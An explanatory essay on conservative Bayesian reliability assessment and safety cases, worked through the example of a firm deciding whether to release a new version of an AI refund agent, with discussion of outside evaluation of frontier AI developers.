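An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. The data soon outweigh the prior when a test produces many failures, but after a test with no failures the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody has evidence for.

Suppose two assessors are each 90% sure that the new version pays the wrong person once in 100,000 requests, and disagree only about the other 10%. The first thinks a bad version would fail once in 1,000 requests. A version that bad would probably have failed within about 750 requests, so after that many clean requests this assessor would be 95% sure that the new version meets the firm's limit of 1 in 10,000. The second thinks a bad version would fail just over once in 10,000 requests, and would need about 8,300 clean requests to be equally sure.

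*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports a larger discrepancy. With a flat prior on the failure rate, a program needs 4,602 failure-free trials to have a 99% probability of completing the next 46 without failure. The requirement rises to 46,861 if the prior keeps only the flat prior's probabilities of a failure rate below 1 in a million and below 1 in 10,000, and is otherwise as unfavourable as possible.

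### The worst prior that fits a partial belief

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The method then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao and colleagues worked this out for a belief of the form "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the engineering goal". The engineering goal is the rate the developers aimed for, which should be lower than the rate they need to claim.

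Call the goal *ε*, the prior confidence in it *θ*, and the claimed limit *p*. A version with failure rate *x* has a clean run of *n* requests with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ. To make the clean run as weak a sign of quality as possible, a pessimist puts the whole of *θ* exactly at *ε*, because a version that meets the goal is least likely to have a clean run there. The remaining 1 − *θ* goes just above *p*, where a version that breaks the limit is most likely to have one. Rates between *ε* and *p* get nothing, since they would count in favour of the claim. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence in the claim that the stated belief allows:

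*c* = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / ( *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ ).

Solving for *n*, and using the fact that both rates are small, gives

*n* ≈ ln( *c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*) ) / (*p* − *ε*).

The refund firm's goal is 1 in 100,000 and its claim is fewer than 1 in 10,000, so *p* − *ε* is 0.00009. With 90% prior confidence and a target of 95%, the logarithm is 0.747 and the firm needs about 8,300 clean requests. Here "95% confidence" means at least a 95% probability that the claim is true, given the stated belief.

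| Prior confidence that the version meets the goal | Clean requests needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

An assessor whose initial confidence is below about 56% needs more failure-free requests than the classical test requires. Neither result is a mistake, because "95% confidence" has a different meaning in each test.

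The same formula produced the earlier figures for self-driving cars. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

As *p* approaches *ε*, the required failure-free run grows without limit, and no run, however long, supports a claim stricter than the goal. The refund firm could support a claim of 1 in 50,000 with about 74,700 failure-free requests, but it could not support 1 in 200,000 with any number of them unless it had grounds for a stricter goal.

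A single failure can greatly increase the amount of testing required. The assessor must then state the lowest failure rate that any version could achieve, because the worst-case assumption is that the good versions fail at that rate. If good versions almost never fail, a failure is strong evidence that this version isn't one of them. With a lowest possible rate of 1 in 100 million, one wrong payment raises the requirement from 8,300 requests to about 99,600, about twice the 47,400 that the classical test requires. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues found that a car would need to drive 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in RAND's analysis.

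They also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question, because any resulting error is always optimistic. Suppose the firm has 1,000 clean requests and wants to budget for wrong payments. The prior above is the worst case for the claim about the limit, and it predicts about 37 wrong payments a month. The worst-case prior for the expected number of wrong payments instead puts the doubtful 10% at about 1 in 950, and it predicts about 99 a month.

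### When trials may not be independent

All of this assumes that each request is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022) give a model for assessors who doubt this assumption in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It adds the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. The trials are independent if this probability equals the overall failure rate, and failures come in bursts if it is higher. At the extreme, either every trial in a run fails or none does, so a version that fails at rate *x* has a failure-free run with probability 1 − *x*, however long the run.

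That extreme case undermines long clean records. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), they show that even slight doubt about independence can make confidence rise for a while and then fall. The refund firm's numbers show the effect if it allows a 1% prior probability that failures cluster:

| Requests | Trials certainly independent, no failures | 1% doubt, no failures | 1% doubt, one isolated failure |
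|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96% | 95% | under 1% |
| 50,000 | 99.9% | 98% | 10% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 92% | 87% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 38% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% | 88% |

*Lowest confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, given 90% prior confidence in a goal of 1 in 100,000 and a best possible rate of 1 in 100 million.*

A version exactly at the goal would pay the wrong person about five times in 500,000 requests, so even a good version is unlikely to have a clean record of that length. A bad version whose failures all occur together could easily have one. In practice, such clustering represents a fault in the test. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be too easy or that the checks on the results may miss failures. If a refund agent appears to make no errors in half a million requests, the firm should recheck its grader.

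One isolated failure rules out the extreme case in which all trials behave alike, because such a run can't contain both failures and successes. That is why, at 500,000 requests, a record with one failure supports the claim better than a record with none. Salako and Zhao conclude that, after a few failures, further failure-free operation eventually brings confidence close to certainty. With the refund firm's numbers, however, confidence recovers only temporarily. It falls to 88% by a million requests and is close to zero by two million, when a version that only just met the goal would have failed about 20 times.

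The effect is extreme, and its size depends on how much the assessor trusts the pessimistic prior. In one of their examples, 100,000 clean tests support a failure rate below about 1 in 21,000 with 99% confidence if the tests are independent. With 0.35% doubt about their independence, the same tests support only a rate below 1 in 10. The supported claim does not weaken in this way if the system might have no faults at all, as the assessor of a simple nuclear shutdown system might believe, because a perfect system would always produce a clean record. Nobody could credibly claim that an agent built on a language model might be faultless. The firm can reduce its doubt more cheaply than by running more of the same test, for instance by planting known wrong payments to see whether the grader catches them.

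### Carrying evidence across an update

Suppose the new version has handled 8,300 requests without a wrong payment, and the firm then rewrites the agent's instructions. Zhao and colleagues count the old record as evidence about the updated version, but only in combination with a second stated belief, the probability *φ* that the update has made the agent no worse.

The least favourable prior now has three cases. With probability *φ* + *θ* − 1, both versions are at the goal. With probability 1 − *θ*, both are just above the limit. With probability 1 − *φ*, the old version was nearly perfect and the update has pushed the rate just above the limit. After *m* clean requests with the old version and *n* with the new one, the weights of these cases are

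(*φ* + *θ* − 1)(1 − *ε*)^(*m* + *n*), (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^(*m* + *n*) and (1 − *φ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

and the confidence is the first weight divided by the sum of all three. The old record does nothing to reduce the third weight, because a nearly perfect old version would have had a clean record anyway.

If the firm is certain that the update did no harm, it needs no further testing. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 2,400 more clean requests. If it is 80% sure, it needs about 21,900, which is more than the 8,300 it needed originally. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. After 69 million clean miles in the old version, a further 19 million were needed with 99% certainty that the update did no harm, and 170 million with 80% certainty.

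Believing that the updated version is probably no worse than its predecessor can leave a firm worse off than starting again, because the analysis gives the updated version no direct credit for meeting the goal, only this weaker premise. A firm that could defend 90% confidence in the updated version itself would do better to start from there. With *φ* at 80%, a very long clean record for the old version even becomes a disadvantage, because it raises the probability that the old version was nearly perfect.

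Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use both kinds of belief. They consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car meets its goal in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer driving scenarios and 14% of winter ones. Here, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones, and extra winter evidence soon stops helping. The paper assumes that the car's software stays the same and leaves updates for later work.

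The refund firm would struggle to defend a high *φ*. It would need hundreds of thousands of requests per version to show directly that an update has not raised the rate of wrong payments, and retraining can change behaviour that the training didn't reward. A small edit to the wording of the agent's messages might justify a *φ* of 99%, but a new underlying model wouldn't.

### Letting each safe period justify the next

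A firm that can't prove a very low failure rate may still be able to show that the next month will probably be safe. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, build a staged scheme on this idea. Each period without a mishap extends the "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the system has a chosen probability of avoiding mishaps.

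In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have one, the pessimist chooses the failure rate that does most damage to the prediction. A high rate would already have shown itself, and a very low one would do little harm in the next period, so the worst rate lies in between. The resulting horizon is a fixed multiple of past operation. For 95% confidence that the next period will be free of mishaps, the prior confidence has to be:

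| Length of the next period, compared with all past operation | Prior confidence needed that the system is free of faults |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 50% |
| Equal | 82% |
| Twice | 88% |
| Five times | 92% |
| A hundred times | 95% |

Long predictions therefore depend almost entirely on what the assessor believed before operation began, while short ones also depend partly on the operating record. A growing fleet also reaches the prediction horizon sooner. If one year of operation justifies five more for a fleet of fixed size, it justifies only about a year and a half more when vehicles join at a constant rate.

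Bishop and colleagues give an example of how a test fleet might grow early on. One car drives for a month without a mishap, which justifies running three cars in the next month and nine in the month after. By then the cars have driven for 13 vehicle-months, enough to justify another 39, or just over four months with nine cars. The assessor wants only 90% confidence in each step.

The scheme suits a vehicle with a simple, thoroughly checked emergency brake in a mine or a factory, but it is a poor fit for the refund agent. The firm plans to follow a first stage of 20,000 requests with one of 100,000. Because the second stage is five times as long, the firm would need 92% confidence that the agent can never pay the wrong person. Bishop and colleagues allow a very low failure rate to be treated as zero, but only while that rate would cause almost no failures in the period ahead. An agent that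 just met the firm's goal of 1 wrong payment in 100,000 requests would have a 63% chance of making at least one in the second stage, so its failure rate is too high to treat as zero.

In this form of the scheme, a single mishap also removes all confidence in the system, and Bishop and colleagues say the scheme must be extended to cover systems that are acceptably safe but sometimes fail. The refund firm can tolerate an occasional wrong payment, so its stopping limits for each stage are a better fit.

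### Records that leave out detail

A firm may have plenty of operational data that lack a detail the analysis needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine records that give the number of failures but not their type. Their example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger.

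Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the record distinguishes kinds of failure, and every version of the analysis requires the same number of clean decisions. After one failure, if the record says only that the monitor failed, a finite run of further clean decisions restores the assessor's confidence. If the record also gives the kind of failure, and the assessor has set a minimum only for the total failure rate, no amount of clean operation restores it. A pessimist can suppose that a good monitor fails almost exclusively in the other way, so this failure would indicate that the monitor isn't good.

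The less detailed record therefore leads to the more reassuring conclusion, even with a conservative method. For the refund firm, the kinds of failure might be paying a fraudster and confusing two customers with the same name. Confidence can recover if the firm justifies a minimum rate for each kind, for example from the records of comparable agents. The permanent loss of confidence comes from how little the assessor was willing to assume. It is better read as a reason to log the kind of failure and settle those minimum rates beforehand than as a judgment of the monitor.

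Salako and Muhammad assume that every label in the record is correct, so their analysis doesn't cover the refund firm's more common problem, which is wrong payments that nobody has reported yet.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

The main objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that its result still depends largely on a belief the assessor must supply. The assessor no longer has to invent a whole prior, but still has to justify the 90%. Lowering that figure to 80% doubles the size of the refund firm's test, and raising it to 95% makes the test unnecessary, so an assessor who wants to approve the release can choose a number that allows it. Salako and Muhammad concede in their 2025 paper that how best to obtain such beliefs from varied evidence is still an open question, and that the beliefs will strongly influence the answer for very strict reliability targets.

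Defenders of the method have several replies. Zhao and colleagues would look at similar systems that passed similar checks and base the figure on the fraction of them that turned out to meet the goal. Salako and Muhammad point to formal procedures for questioning experts, which US nuclear regulators used in a large study of reactor risk, and advise repeating the analysis with every value that seems defensible. Bishop and colleagues argue that anyone who starts operating a system has already judged it probably safe enough. On this view, the method only makes that judgement explicit, so that others can challenge it.

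Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, take the argument further. If a safety claim has probability *θ* of being right, and the failure rate is at most *ε* when it is right and *h* when it is wrong, then the chance of failure on the next trial is at most

*θε* + (1 − *θ*)*h*.

The second term usually dominates. Suppose regulators are 99% sure that an aircraft's failure rate is below 1 in a billion, and that it would be no worse than 1 in 1,000 if they were wrong. The chance of failure on the next flight could then be as high as about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed rate. Similarly, suppose the refund agent would fail at most once in 1,000 requests if the firm's 90% belief were wrong. The firm should then allow for up to 218 wrong payments in the first month. Making the goal ten times stricter would lower that only to 202,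 while raising confidence in the original goal to 99% would lower it to 40. The useful evidence is therefore about how often similar claims turn out to be false, and by how much. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect this evidence.

That is a good answer to the charge that the method hides its assumptions, but it is less help to a firm that has to produce a number next week. If the refund firm relied on its own history, it would need 29 earlier versions that had all met the goal to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of its versions do. Ten successful versions would show only that at least 74% do. Under the classical test, checking that even one of them had met a goal of 1 failure in 100,000 requests would take about 300,000 failure-free requests, more than the firm hopes to save.

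The firm would therefore rely mostly on judgement, informed by its replays and its forecast from near failures. It must not count the same evidence twice, so if its 90% confidence comes from 200,000 clean replays, it can't also add them to the run of clean requests. A cautious firm might use 70% confidence instead, which would still shorten the classical test by nearly a quarter.

### Use with language models

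No published work appears to apply conservative Bayesian inference to a language model. The method's worked examples concern self-driving cars, nuclear protection systems and other safety-critical software.

The most closely related paper is *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which Zhao co-wrote. It defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without failure, given the mix of tasks that users send. Like the AISI software described earlier, it groups tasks into topics and wider domains. It uses a set of priors instead of one and reports the full range of conclusions they allow, whereas conservative Bayesian inference reports only the worst.

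Its creators designed it for separate tasks, each in a fresh session, and say that agents with memory and tools would need a different model. The refund firm could still apply Zhao's formula by treating each complete request as one trial, as long as one customer's request doesn't affect how the agent handles the next.

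## Writing and judging the case for release

The refund firm now has test scores, a forecast of rare failures and a plan for a staged release, and someone must judge what they justify together. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the method to a British committee of the 1970s, which found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore required operators to assess their own risks, choose their own controls and commission independent audits.

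### Joining evidence to a claim

The firm starts with a claim and its conditions: "With its present model, instructions and payment tools, the new version pays the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests from current customers." If any of those conditions changes, the firm has to make the case again.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate what the evidence is from what it means. For example, the evidence might be that the grader found no wrong payment in 3,000 simulated requests. From this, the firm concludes that the agent pays the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 900 requests, assuming that the grader catches 90% of wrong payments and that the simulated requests resemble real ones and are independent of one another. Bloomfield and Rushby call such assumptions side-claims and list them separately because much of the remaining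 doubt usually lies there.

A defeater is a reason the argument might be wrong, such as a kind of fraud missing from the simulated requests. The firm has to refute each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. It also has to consider the remaining risks together, since many small ones may add up to an unacceptable total. Listing the defeaters before release also gives the firm a record of what would overturn its case.

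People are bad at finding flaws in their own arguments. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without favouring what one already believes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends explicitly assigning outsiders to try to refute the argument.

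### When pieces of evidence share an assumption

Suppose the simulated requests leave the firm 90% confident in a claim, and a replay of past conversations would do the same on its own. If the reasons for doubt were unrelated, the two 10% doubts would multiply to 1%, and the firm would be 99% confident. But the same grader marked both sets of transcripts. If half of each doubt comes from the possibility that the grader cannot recognise some wrong payments, the combined confidence is only 94.7%. More studies with that grader could not raise it above 95%. Checking a sample of payments against customers' bank records would help more, because it doesn't rely on the grader.

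In a similar case from Bloomfield and Rushby, assessors are 95% sure from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% sure from a separate analysis of the code. If the two methods fail independently, confidence in the claim is 99.5%. If the assessors are only 90% sure of that independence, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 0.9 and get 89.5%.

That is less than testing gave alone, so it is too low to be the best estimate. Even if the two methods overlapped completely, the testing would still justify 95% confidence. Allowing for that gives about 99%, which leaves roughly twice the doubt of the independent case. The multiplication gives a safe lower limit, but it treats the evidence as worthless if the side-claim is false.

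### The dispute over numbers

Safety cases contain many claims that can't be checked by counting, such as "our experts have thought of every important kind of fraud". Some researchers assign a probability to each claim and use these to calculate confidence in the conclusion. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed ways of doing this and found that nine gave implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for their analysis.

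One method scored the support for a safety argument covering 21 hazards at 0.80 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence on one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence, the score fell only to 0.77. They then merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or its evidence, and the score fell to 0.08. With another method, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89% to 86% when confidence in the completeness of the hazard list dropped from 85% to 0.1%.

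They also objected that few of the proposals explain how to use the result. A reader told that confidence is 80% can't tell whether that is enough to release the system. They put the burden of proof on the people proposing the methods, who had mostly offered single illustrative examples.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people should check the logic and look for defeaters before calculating. A hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence would then stop the case rather than be masked by an average. They also call some of the examples contrived, because real arguments divide naturally into parts. They now advise against general use of their own earlier formulas, which gave very low confidence in the main claim regardless of the argument. They think the numbers should be used to compare arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile.

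This answers the worst counterexamples, but only if people notice the weak claim. The new method also rests on worked examples, while Graydon and Holloway wanted evidence that different assessors reach similar numbers and that systems with higher numbers have fewer accidents.

Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a case that a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, could not help much with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the fragment's main claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. They doubt that anyone could reach that level for judgements about the future, though an argument with several independent lines of support might need less.

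In another example, a developer claims it will take a dangerous system offline within a week. To do so, it must detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and then remove the system. Barrett and colleagues estimate the probabilities of these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Bloomfield and Rushby confirm that multiplying them is correct because each step depends on the one before. The probability of completing all three is therefore 22%.

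To make such estimates reproducible, Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts. Reproducible estimates are useful but not necessarily accurate. As Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always returned "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable.

The refund firm should therefore give numbers for what it has counted and state its other assumptions in words. It can still try a range of probabilities for those assumptions to find out which assumption matters most. It shouldn't give its managers a single figure for the whole case.

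### Deciding when the evidence is inconclusive

How sure the firm needs to be depends on which mistake costs more. If releasing a bad version costs *L* and holding back a good one costs *G*, release has the lower expected cost only when the probability that the version is good exceeds

*L* / (*L* + *G*).

If a bad release does 19 times as much harm as a needless delay, the firm has to be 95% sure that the version is good before releasing it. The firm needs less certainty for a small first stage because a bad version can do less damage there, which lowers *L*.

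In a safety case, the operator has to show that the system is safe enough. If the reviewer had to prove that it was dangerous, a small and noisy test would favour release, as it does under the "no detected harm" rule. Cars and aircraft have standards that match the amount of safety work to the risk. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standards, so developers decide for themselves how much safety work is enough.

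The firm also needs a default for when the evidence is inconclusive. The obvious choice is to keep the old version, since it works and the staff know its faults. This still carries risk, because the old version may pay the wrong person more often than the new one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in November 2026, has a related default. Its threshold for progress sped up by AI applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up, so inconclusive measurements alone don't keep the company below the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had already read the evidence that way. The rule covers only when a threshold applies, not whether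 to release a model, and it relies on the company's own forecast.

A default is useful only if the firm keeps to it. In August, thezvi argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that developers should honour thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count. On this view, developers may loosen a rule on good evidence, but they should need much stronger reasons when a release is pending. The refund firm could let its managers change a stopping limit only between stages, and require them to record the reason in writing.

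### What a reviewer should ask for

| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The margin of error is wider for all refund tasks than for these 60. |
| Items and clusters | Sixty tasks in 15 groups may carry only as much information as 24 independent ones. |
| Trials per item | With one trial each, nobody can tell a task the agent always fails from one it sometimes fails. |
| Power | The 60 tasks had at best about a 43% chance of detecting a 10-point gain, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the versions are equal. |
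| Analysis plan, with its date | With a 5-point margin, the new version passes as "no worse" on a 90% interval and fails on a 95% one. |
| Grader error | A grader that wrongly flags 1 good transcript in 1,000 raises about ten false alarms for each real wrong payment at the firm's limit. |
| Failures and near failures | A clean run of 3,000 requests still allows a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and near failures suggest how much worse the untested requests could be. |
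| Differences between test and use | An unrealistic test environment caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4. |

*The 43% assumes paired results with a correlation of 0.5 and ignores the groups.*

The reviewer should also ask for a record of changes to the test, because without one they can't tell whether a result came from the first attempt or was the best of twenty. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators who adjust a test as they go to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

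### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

A reviewer may see all the evidence and still be unable to show it to anyone else. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is a clear example. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

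Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

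METR reduced this problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German version of METR's report, much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, since another expert might have read the same data differently.

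Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluators' results useful now that leading companies have promised those evaluators access. The distinction in its title is right, because access informs the evaluator, but the public has evidence only if it can follow the reasoning from data to conclusion.

Access to non-public data is still valuable. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with non-public data and found that the report understated the acceleration of AI development. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey. METR could explain its reasons, so readers can weigh that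 criticism.

Some redactions also matter more than others. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, METR stated that, except where the report noted it, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Every reviewer should make such a statement. Secure computing set-ups may let more reviewers examine data without copying it. In MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Carly Tryens calls this a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. It would let a second team check the first team's interpretation of the data, though the public would still see only conclusions.

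The refund firm can't publish its customers' bank details either. But it can let an auditor recount the wrong payments from the original records and publish the count, the number of requests, the definition of a wrong payment and a description of anything the firm withheld.

### The refund agent's release case

The firm proposes to let the new version, with its current model, instructions and payment tools, handle the first stage of 20,000 requests. The firm's task-by-task records show that nine tasks went from fail to pass and three from pass to fail.

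| Claim about the new version | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It completes most refund tasks of the kind the experts write | 48 of 60, with an interval of 60% to 91% | Supported |
| It completes more of them than the old version | A 10-point gain, with an interval of about −9 to +28 | Unsupported |
| It pays the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 900 ordinary requests | No wrong payments found in 3,000 simulated requests | Supported, if those requests resemble real ones |
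| It does so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests | A forecast of 54 a month against a limit of 200, which relies on a straight line far beyond the data | Unsupported |
| It refuses fraudsters who have taken over a customer's account | The test requests included none | Untested |
| It is as careful with customers as in tests | Nobody has compared the two | Untested |
| The firm can switch back to the old version within an hour | Nobody has rehearsed it | Untested |

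*Both intervals assume a correlation of 0.5 within the 15 groups.*

The case assumes that the grader catches 90% of wrong payments and that the simulated requests are independent. The firm will withdraw the case if the grader misses more than 10% of the wrong payments the firm plants to test it, if anyone changes the model, instructions or tools, or if a fifth wrong payment occurs within the 20,000 requests.

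The evidence justifies only the first stage of release, and only after the firm has rehearsed the switch back and run the agent against staged account takeovers. Until then, the old version stays in use. If the first stage goes well, the firm can widen the release to 100,000 requests under the stopping limit it has already set. The 1 in 10,000 claim won't be supported until the new version has handled about 37,500 real requests without a wrong payment, or about 57,600 with one, and customers have had time to report any errors.
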